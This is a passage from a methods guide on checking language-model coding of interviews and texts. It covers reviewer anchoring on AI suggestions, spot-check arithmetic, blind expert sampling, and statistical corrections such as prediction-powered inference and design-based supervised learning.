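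Experts also miss errors in judgements that are closer to qualitative coding. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. In *DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025), 18 qualitative researchers analysed Reddit posts with a coding tool. Many questioned and reworked the tool's codes, but novices sometimes trusted fluent output too much. The participants' final codes stayed close to the tool's, which could mean that its suggestions were good or that the participants had anchored on them.

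A reviewer's confidence does not reliably show whether they have missed an error. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision-support tool were right 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy.

However, trust does not always build up during a session. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) gave students label suggestions from older, simpler models. One group accepted 73% of them at first and 72% later, and another accepted 68% and then 69%, so the students did not become less critical. Beck and colleagues similarly found that starting with three correct or three incorrect figures made no difference to how people judged the rest. People may instead bring their trust with them. Workers who liked AI and automation missed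 more errors than those who were sceptical, and this attitude mattered more than their age or sex.

### Grading a model with labels it influenced

Anchoring can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the majority choices of workers who had not seen them, and the average F1 was 0.47. When they scored the same labels against the choices of workers who had seen them as suggestions, the average F1 rose to 0.79. For the label on health education and support, it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose about as much when workers saw that model's suggestions.

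Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Let *A* be the share of passages on which the model and an independent coder agree, and *k* the share of the remaining passages on which a reviewer gives way after seeing the model's code. Then

measured agreement = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *k*

If reviewers truly agree with 60% of the codes and give way on half of the rest (*k* = 0.5), the measured agreement is 80%. A statement such as "our staff reviewed every code and kept 80% of them" is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows *k*.

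Agreement between reviewers rises for the same reason. In the New York experiment, all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Two reviewers who start from the same suggestions are not independent, so a high kappa between them is weak evidence that the codes are right. Expert reference codes have to come from people who have not seen the model's answers.

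### What five checks can find

Many analysts check a handful of items instead of everything. If a share *p* of the items is wrong and errors are independent, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If they recognise only a share *d* of them, *p* × *d* replaces *p*. For a less reliable reviewer, the table uses 31%, the rate at which crowd workers caught conceptual errors in the emissions figures.

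| Items that are wrong | Errors the reviewer recognises | Chance that five checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 41% | 29 |
| 10% | 31% | 15% | 96 |
| 1.2% | All | 6% | About 250 |
| 1.2% | 31% | 2% | About 800 |

The 1.2% figure is the strict error rate from the focus group audit described earlier. If five checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

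In *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data*, Dhanoa, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe using Microsoft 365 Copilot to analyse 23 interviews about emotions and assessment in medical training. Copilot accepted only one file per chat, so they merged the transcripts and put a heading with the participant's ID above each one. They then made "approximately five random checks" that Copilot was taking quotations from the right participant.

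Five checks are not unreasonable for that purpose. If Copilot had ignored the headings and attributed half of the quotations to the wrong person, five checks would have had a 97% chance of catching at least one mistake. But they could easily have missed an occasional mix-up, and they were not meant to test whether the codes were right.

The researchers also knew the interviews well, because they had already analysed them by hand. Comparing the two analyses revealed a problem that the spot check was not designed to find. The team had decided to record an emotion only if a participant named it, but Copilot listed the assessment platform's lack of user-friendliness as a negative emotion. A reviewer who did not know the team's rule might have accepted this, since people do get annoyed with bad software. Rerunning the same prompts on the same data also produced different participant IDs and counts.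 The study is not a good precedent for validating a whole analysis with five checks.

### Coding before looking

The best-tested remedy is for reviewers to record their own answer before they see the model's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and half were plausible but wrong. One group answered before seeing the recommendation and could then revise, while another saw the recommendation first.

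| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the recommendation was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Gave the AI's wrong plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the recommendation was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the recommendation was wrong, those who answered first did about as well as a third group that had no AI. Those who answered first still benefited from good advice, switching from a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5% of cases where the recommendation was correct. The small difference in the last row was not statistically significant, but the study was not large enough to rule out a modest disadvantage. Answering first did not protect people completely, since they still abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 10.3% of cases where the recommendation was wrong.

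The procedure is easy to apply to interview coding, although coding an interview is harder than choosing among fixed options and few real tools are wrong half of the time. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classified short texts in several languages, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own judgements. Acting as a second reader, the model found some examples that people had overlooked, including an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian.

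### Reading for what is missing

Finding missed passages requires going back to the transcripts. Sampling the uncoded segments helps, but it can falsely reassure the checker when a code is rare. Suppose the clinic's transcripts contain 1,000 segments, 60 of which describe a clash with work, and the model correctly codes 40 of them and no others. That leaves 20 missed segments among the 960 uncoded ones. Someone who reads 50 of these 960 at random has about a one in three chance of finding none of the missed segments, although the model has missed a third of the clashes.

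Reading whole transcripts also gives reviewers context that a single segment lacks. A participant in *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026), a small user study, noticed that the tool often captured an interviewee's claim but missed the example that came later. A reviewer who saw only the extracted sentence would have had no reason to look for the example.

The reviewer should ideally do this reading without the model's list of themes. Before the four policy experts assigned topics, they worked in pairs to develop the list from a separate set of interviews. The pair who saw GPT-4's topics mostly merged or deleted them and ended up with 12, while the pair who worked without them produced 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form. These included policing and surveillance, which the experts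 insisted on keeping. Most were rare, but civil society advocacy accounted for 16.4% of the topic coverage in those interviews.

People who don't read the task carefully also seem more likely to accept errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who used a language model that researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task, while those who resisted it read the task carefully. Careful readers may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that careful reading made the difference.

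One way to reduce the experts' work is to have several models code the same texts and send experts only the disagreements, as *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) does when revising a codebook. This works well for finding difficult passages, but it cannot find the ones that every model misses. In the study of teachers' messages, 32% of the codes that human coders had assigned were not assigned by any of the five models.

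### Who should review, and what they should see

Paying reviewers more for accuracy may not help. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. They also required some workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66%). A coding tool should still require as much effort to accept a code as to reject it, for example by having the reviewer mark the words that support their decision.

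Reviewers also need to know the subject. The evidence for this comes mostly from tasks such as reading mammograms and emissions tables. None of these experiments compared community members with outsiders on the same interviews, so there is good reason to expect local knowledge to help in interview research, but no measurement of how much.

Hiding who assigned each code prevents reviewers from favouring people or machines. *Agreement Is Not Quality* is the fullest test of this. Three trained people and five models applied 72 codes to the teachers' messages. A specialist with teaching experience, who had not done any of the coding, then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing their source. When the specialist clearly preferred one set in a pair from a person and a model, it was the person's 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its comparisons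 with people, GPT-5.5 49.1%, GPT-4o 39.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 37.3%.

The results for individual codes show why domain knowledge still matters. When only a person or only a model had applied the code for "tiered scaffolding", which means adjusting support to pupils' levels, the specialist endorsed 86% of the human decisions and 27% of the models'. The specialist preferred the human coding on 15 such codes, which depend on recognising a teaching purpose that the message does not state, but preferred the models' coding on 12 others. For questions that encourage deeper inquiry, the specialist endorsed 65% of the models' decisions and 23% of the human ones, because the trained coders had often missed these questions.

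These rates are rough because the typical code had only 18 disputed pairs, and another specialist might have judged some of them differently. A project with a similar codebook should run a small blind comparison for each important code. Otherwise, its experts could spend time correcting codes that the model applies better than they do.

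## How much expert coding is needed, and when the model is worth using

Experts can estimate how often the model is wrong by coding a random sample without seeing the model's codes. The number of corrections reviewers make is not a good estimate, because reviewers tend to accept the codes they are shown. The analyst can also use the expert-coded sample to correct the results, but in some projects the sample has to be so large that the model saves hardly any work.

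### Drawing and coding the sample

The analyst should finish the codebook and prompt on other texts before testing the model on the expert sample. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* revised codebooks with 6,595 unlabelled utterances from 165 sessions, and the revision software had no access to the sessions or expert labels in the test set. If an analyst adjusts the prompt until the model does well on the expert sample, the model will make fewer errors there than in the other texts, and any correction based on the sample will be too small. Using the same sample to pick the best of several models causes a milder version of this problem.

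The sample has to be random within each group that the study compares, because the model may make different errors in the first hundred interviews, or the shortest ones, than in the rest. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that experts code 5–10% of the texts, but a number is a better target than a percentage because precision depends mainly on how many texts the experts code. Five percent of 1,000 interviews is 50, or 25 in each of two equal groups. If a code applies to around 20% of the interviews in each group, the difference estimated from the expert codes alone would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large for most purposes. Five percent of 100,000 is 5,000, far more than most projects need.

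Simple random sampling works poorly for rare codes. If a code applies to 2% of texts, 100 random texts will contain about two examples. Fang and colleagues advise aiming for a balance of categories in the expert sample. Nobody knows the expert codes in advance, but the analyst can draw more heavily from texts to which the model gave the rare code, as long as every text has a known chance of selection above zero. The analyst then weights each sampled text by the inverse of that chance, so a text with a one in twenty chance counts as twenty texts.

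Experts then code the sample blind. At least two of them should code part of it independently. If they often disagree, the codebook needs work before anyone can judge the model. Fang and colleagues also mention a shortcut in which a strong language model drafts the reference codes and people verify them. This saves time, but the verifiers may anchor on the draft, and the count would then omit errors that the two models share.

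For each group, the analyst calculates the average error with a confidence interval, and the rates of false positives and missed cases. Kotte argues that, when choosing between models, one with a slightly lower F1 may be preferable if it gets the distribution of categories right. He also warns that models err in different directions, so switching models partway through a project could reverse its conclusion.

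With these figures, the analyst can correct the results, restrict the model's codes to uses where the errors matter less, or abandon them.

### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. To estimate a share, the analyst calculates

corrected share = model's share in the other texts − model's average error in the expert sample

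where the error is the model's code minus the expert code. Survey statisticians already used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, without assuming anything about how good the model is.

In the earlier diabetes clinic example, the model coded a clash with work for 22% of patients born in the country and 30% of those born abroad, although the true share was 20% in both groups. Suppose the clinic has 600 interviews from each group. Experts code 100 randomly chosen interviews per group, and the model codes the other 500, producing the 22% and 30% figures.

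| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share in 500 interviews | 22% | 30% |
| Expected average error in the expert sample | +2 points | +10 points |
| Corrected share | 20% | 20% |
| Standard error after correction | 3.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Standard error from the expert codes alone | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |

The false gap disappears on average. In any one study it will not disappear exactly, because 100 interviews give only a rough estimate of the average error. The standard error for each group is

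√(variance of the errors / *n* + variance of the model's codes / *N*)

where *n* is the 100 expert-coded interviews and *N* the other 500. For the difference between the groups, it comes to 5.2 points, against 5.7 from the expert codes alone. Experts could reach the same precision without the model by coding 120 interviews per group instead of 100. Writing and testing a prompt would probably take longer than coding the extra 40 interviews. For patients born abroad, where the model makes more mistakes, the correction is even slightly less precise than ignoring the model.

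*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by giving the model's codes less weight when they are less informative:

corrected share = experts' share + *λ* × (model's share in the other texts − model's share in the expert sample)

If *λ* is 0, the model's codes have no effect, and if it is 1, the result is the simple correction. The method chooses the *λ* that minimizes the standard error. In the clinic example, where the model is wrong about one patient in ten, the best values of *λ* are about 0.66 for patients born in the country and 0.48 for those born abroad. They reduce the standard error of the difference to 4.2 points, a worthwhile gain that matches the precision of about 185 expert codes per group.

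A more accurate model or a larger collection of texts helps further. In the next table, the better model finds 95% of the real clashes and wrongly codes a clash for 2% of the other patients in both groups. Experts still code 100 interviews per group, and their codes alone would give a standard error of 5.7 points.

| Model | Other interviews per group | Simple correction | With the best weights |
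|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's model | 500 | 5.2 points | 4.2 points |
| The clinic's model | 5,000 | 4.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Better model | 500 | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Better model | 5,000 | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |

Ten times as many interviews would improve the clinic's result only a little, because the estimate of the model's error would still come from 100 interviews per group. Even with unlimited interviews, the simple correction would not get below 4.4 points.

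### How many expert codes to plan for

The standard error formula implies that, with the best weights and a very large collection of texts, the model removes a share of the variance equal to the square of the correlation between its codes and the experts'. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, 0.7 about half, and 0.3 only 9%. The counts given earlier for ChatGPT-5 in the focus group comparison imply a correlation of 0.32 with the expert panel, so a model at that level would save about a tenth of the expert coding.

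Suppose the clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of eight points between its two groups. Experts working alone would have to code about 390 interviews per group. With 5,000 further interviews in each group and the best weights, the clinic's model would reduce this to about 185 and the better model to about 65. At ten minutes an interview, the clinic's model would save about 68 hours of expert time, minus the time spent on the prompt, the software and the analysis.

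Very small expert samples are risky even when the formula allows them. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) found that corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels in regressions with four explanatory variables. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for normally distributed data. If experts code *n* texts, *PPI++* beats the expert codes alone only if the correlation between the model's codes and the experts' codes is above 1/√(*n* − 2). This minimum is 0.10 for 100 texts and 0.21 for 25. Most usable models would exceed it, but the gain just above the minimum is tiny.

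The analyst can sometimes get more information from the same model by saving its probabilities. A response is coded *Work* whether the model gives that code a probability of 52% or 99%, but 99% is much stronger evidence. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the full set of probabilities instead of only the top label can materially affect the precision of corrected regressions.

All of this depends on how the analyst drew the expert sample. Song and colleagues show that if the chance of being in that sample depends on what the experts are coding, every method gives biased results, including one that uses only the expert codes. They also show, with data on house prices, that using the same observations to train a model and to correct it produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

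### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for regressions in which the code is the outcome. Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, trains a small statistical model to predict the expert code from the language model's code and anything else known about the text. It then corrects the predictions using the known chance that each text had of reaching the experts. The corrected value for each text is

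prediction + (*R* / *π*) × (expert code − prediction)

where *R* is 1 if an expert coded the text and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the chance of selection. In the clinic example, *π* is 100/600, or one in six. If the prediction for an interview is 0.3 and no expert coded it, its value stays at 0.3. If an expert coded it as *Work*, the value becomes 0.3 + 6 × 0.7 = 4.5, and if the expert decided against *Work*, it becomes 0.3 − 6 × 0.3 = −1.5. Neither number makes sense for a single patient. But each expert-coded interview stands in for six, so its prediction error has to count six times, and the averages come out right.

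DSL splits the texts into parts (five in the paper's experiments) and predicts each part with a small model trained on the others, so that the model never predicts codes it was trained on. The analyst then runs the planned regression on the corrected values. With large samples, the estimates and confidence intervals are valid however biased the language model is, as long as the analyst knows *π* and it is never zero. Because *π* can differ from text to text, DSL suits samples that deliberately include more texts with a rare code.

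Egami and colleagues tested DSL by estimating shares in 17 sets of texts. They used 100 expert labels per set and took the other labels from Flan-UL2, an older open model. On misinformation, Flan-UL2 was right 77.6% of the time. Its uncorrected share was off by 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true share in 0.6% of trials. With DSL, the interval contained the true share in 96.2% of trials, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On toxic language, where Flan-UL2 was right only 56.6% of the time, DSL also fixed the bias but reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points, too little to make the model worth using.

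Another test used GPT-3 to code 10,000 bills from the US Congress. DSL's typical error was 14% lower than that of the expert labels alone, and 31% lower when GPT-3 had five examples to follow. GPT-3 is long out of date, and a better model would make DSL more precise, but the corrected results were already unbiased.

DSL has limits that matter for interview studies. Researchers need the whole collection when they draw the sample for expert coding, so a project that keeps adding interviews from new clinics would need new expert codes. The original method covers codes used as an outcome, not as an explanatory variable. Like prediction-powered inference, DSL corrects averages and regression coefficients but not individual codes. Even with a corrected estimate that 20% of patients have a clash with work, the clinic would not know which patients to phone.

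### A test of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues, whose study of wrong conclusions was described earlier, also tested whether expert labels could reduce them. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by the model's lowest stated confidence, or with software that predicted where the model was likely to be wrong. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels, or mixed them and applied a statistical correction. Where the analysis used a model's labels, they chose the model at random, always used GPT-4o, or used whichever model did best on the human-labelled texts. Combining these choices gave 21 remedies.

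Using only 100 randomly chosen human labels gave a false positive rate of around 10%. Adding the model's labels for the remaining texts without a correction raised it to between 30% and 38%. Replacing a few of the model's labels with human ones therefore does little good.

The corrections reduced false positives. Confidence-driven inference, which sends more of the doubtful texts to people and adjusts for this selection, reached the intended 5% false positive rate with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections missed more real differences, with false negative rates up to 60 percentage points higher than those of the uncorrected mixtures. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, compared with 31–50% for the models' labels alone, and no remedy that used a model did better on average. How people chose the texts made little difference.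 Choosing the best model on the labelled sample reduced the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

(The paper's advice to researchers says that human labels alone give the lowest false positive rates. Its own results put confidence-driven inference lower, at 5% against about 10%.)

### The case for the corrections

Defenders of the corrections can fairly argue that the 60-point rise in false negatives comes from comparing them with the wrong baseline, the uncorrected mixtures. A test that gives a significant result in a third of the cases where there is no difference will also give one in many of the cases where there is a difference, partly by luck. A test that always gave a significant result would have no false negatives at all. Baumann and colleagues call the rise an inherent statistical trade-off rather than a failure of the method. A small expert sample misses real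 differences with or without a model. With the clinic's standard error of 5.2 points, a true gap of eight points would be significant only about one time in three.

Corrected estimates should be compared with estimates from the same expert labels used alone, and the evidence on this comparison conflicts. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues tested simple prediction-powered inference and DSL against expert labels alone on four datasets, using labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 and a version of BERT, an older type of language model. On average, both corrections came closer than the expert labels alone to the result that expert labels for every text would have given. DSL was usually the better of the two, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why.

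Baumann and colleagues found that with 1,000 labels, using the human labels alone gave the best balance of false positives and false negatives at every significance threshold. In theory, a well-weighted correction should be at least as precise as human labels alone in large samples. One likely reason they found otherwise is that many of their datasets were small. They let the human-labelled sample make up as much as 70% of a dataset, which leaves few other texts for the model to label. Dividing by small selection probabilities can also make estimates unstable. In addition, Baumann and colleagues counted significant results, while Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far off the estimates were, and a method that does well on one of these measures can do badly on the other.

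The analyst should calculate both the corrected estimate and the estimate from the expert codes alone. If the corrected estimate's interval is not clearly narrower, the model was not worth using. The analyst should decide in advance which estimate will be the main one, because choosing afterwards would be another way to pick a significant result. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models mislabel online conversations, recommends reporting the estimate from human labels, with an interval.

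The expert codes may be wrong too. All of these methods move the result towards what the experts would have found if they had coded everything, so they also reproduce the experts' mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels should therefore not automatically be preferred when people and models disagree. This is a good reason to fix the codebook first, but a weaker argument against expert samples, because their three coders had no training in the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more often. For interviews, experts who know the setting may also have information that the codebook lacks.

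### Small classifiers, votes and second models

Some analysts skip the language model and use the expert codes to train a small classifier, as Ashwin and colleagues did in Cox's Bazar. Ashwin and colleagues recommend this partly because an analyst needs expert codes anyway to check a language model for bias. The argument is weaker with current language models because they need only a codebook, whereas a classifier needs enough examples of every code. The Cox's Bazar study had 789 coded interviews, more than many projects collect. A classifier still has advantages for sensitive interviews, because it runs on an ordinary computer and no vendor can change it.

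An analyst can use both. DSL already trains a small model that can take the language model's code as one of its inputs. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) train a model on part of the expert-coded data, use the rest to correct it, and rotate the parts so that every expert code is used for both training and correction. They found that this gives more statistical power than setting some expert codes aside only for training.

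Having several models vote requires no expert time. If three models each miscode 10% of texts and their errors are independent, the majority miscodes only 2.8%. If all three instead miscode the same 6% of texts, and only their remaining errors are independent, the majority miscodes 6.5%, and almost all of those errors are shared. Voting removes most of the random errors but leaves the systematic ones, which do the most damage to comparisons between groups. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends combining models and prompts to reduce random variation, but it still requires an expert sample to correct the bias.

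Different models often make the same errors. In Törnberg's dialect test, all 19 models were more likely to find anger in the African American English version of a text, so adding models from other companies to a majority vote would not have corrected that error.

A second model that checks the first has the same weakness. If the first model is wrong about 10% of texts and the checker makes the same mistake on 60% of those, at least 6% of all codes will be wrong but approved. If the checker also rejects 5% of the correct codes, somebody will have to read another 4.5% of all texts. Analysts can't know any of these percentages for their own project without expert codes.

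Disagreement between models is still a good guide to which texts the experts should check. Nakamura and colleagues replicated 14 political science tasks, and in seven of them the three human coders agreed relatively well. On those seven, the models' disagreement score was 0.075 when the coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split, on a scale where 0.5 means the models divided evenly. But disputed texts alone are a bad sample for estimating errors, because they leave out the errors that all the models share. If the analyst wants to send the experts more of the disputed texts, the undisputed texts also need a known chance of selection, as in DSL.

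### Choosing by task, stakes and expertise

Unless otherwise noted, the table is for a current model and a codebook that two people can apply in much the same way. The sample sizes are rough guides based on the calculations above.

| Task | Stakes | Expertise available | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages for people to read | Low | Any | Use the model, and read some of the text it did not select |
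| Internal overview of thousands of survey answers | Low | A day or two of expert time | Use the model, have experts code about 100 random answers, and avoid comparing groups |
| Published shares or group comparisons, thousands of texts | High | Experts can code 200 or more texts per group | Correct the results and report the expert-only estimate beside them |
| The same, with a few hundred texts or fewer | High | Experts who know the setting | Have people code everything |
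| A code on which experts disagree | Any | Experts who know the setting | Revise the codebook first, then report a range if disagreement remains |
| Decisions about individual people | High | Experts who know the setting | Have a person read each text, because correction only fixes averages |
| Interviews from a community nobody on the team knows | High | None | Do not automate until someone with that knowledge can code a sample |
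| Reflexive thematic analysis | Depends on the study | The researcher | Interpret the interviews yourself, and use a model at most to look for overlooked passages |

Most interview studies fall in the row for a few hundred texts or fewer. With 30 interviews, experts would have to code every one to provide a proper sample, so automation saves no work on any question that needs a reliable count. The corrections are for organisations with thousands of transcripts or open survey answers.

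For reflexive work, an expert-coded sample cannot show whether the model is worth using, because there is no true share to estimate. Ornelas and colleagues held a workshop with 25 experienced software engineering researchers, who saw possible gains in speed and scale but regarded models as support for interpretation, not a substitute for it.

A project may need more than one row of the table. The clinic could correct the shares for *Transport* and *Work*, drop the model's codes for *Staff* if they correlate poorly with the experts', and have a researcher read every interview in which a patient gave the clinic an excuse.

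### What journals and funders require

There is no common standard for how much expert coding an automated analysis needs before publication. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed papers from eight leading social science journals that used language models for measurement. The models' output was often central to the findings, but validation of that output was "inconsistent and limited", and norms were still emerging. Publication in a respected journal therefore does not guarantee that anyone tested the codes properly.

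Many methods papers have not called for such tests. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as coders or gave advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommended the models, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address validation. Only four mentioned that wrong labels could lead to false conclusions in later analysis.

Authors should read their journal's and funder's instructions before they start coding, because they cannot preregister a model or draw a blind sample after the analysis is finished. Even if the instructions don't require it, the paper should state how the analyst drew the expert sample, each text's chance of selection, and whether the experts saw the model's codes, because readers cannot judge a corrected result without this information. It should also give the error rates for each group and the estimate from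 the expert codes alone. Nakamura and colleagues recommend publishing the codebook and the levels of agreement between coders. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every model and prompt tested and releasing both the human and the model's labels with the analysis code. Interview transcripts are often too sensitive to publish, but a table of codes without the text can usually be published and is enough for someone else to repeat the correction.
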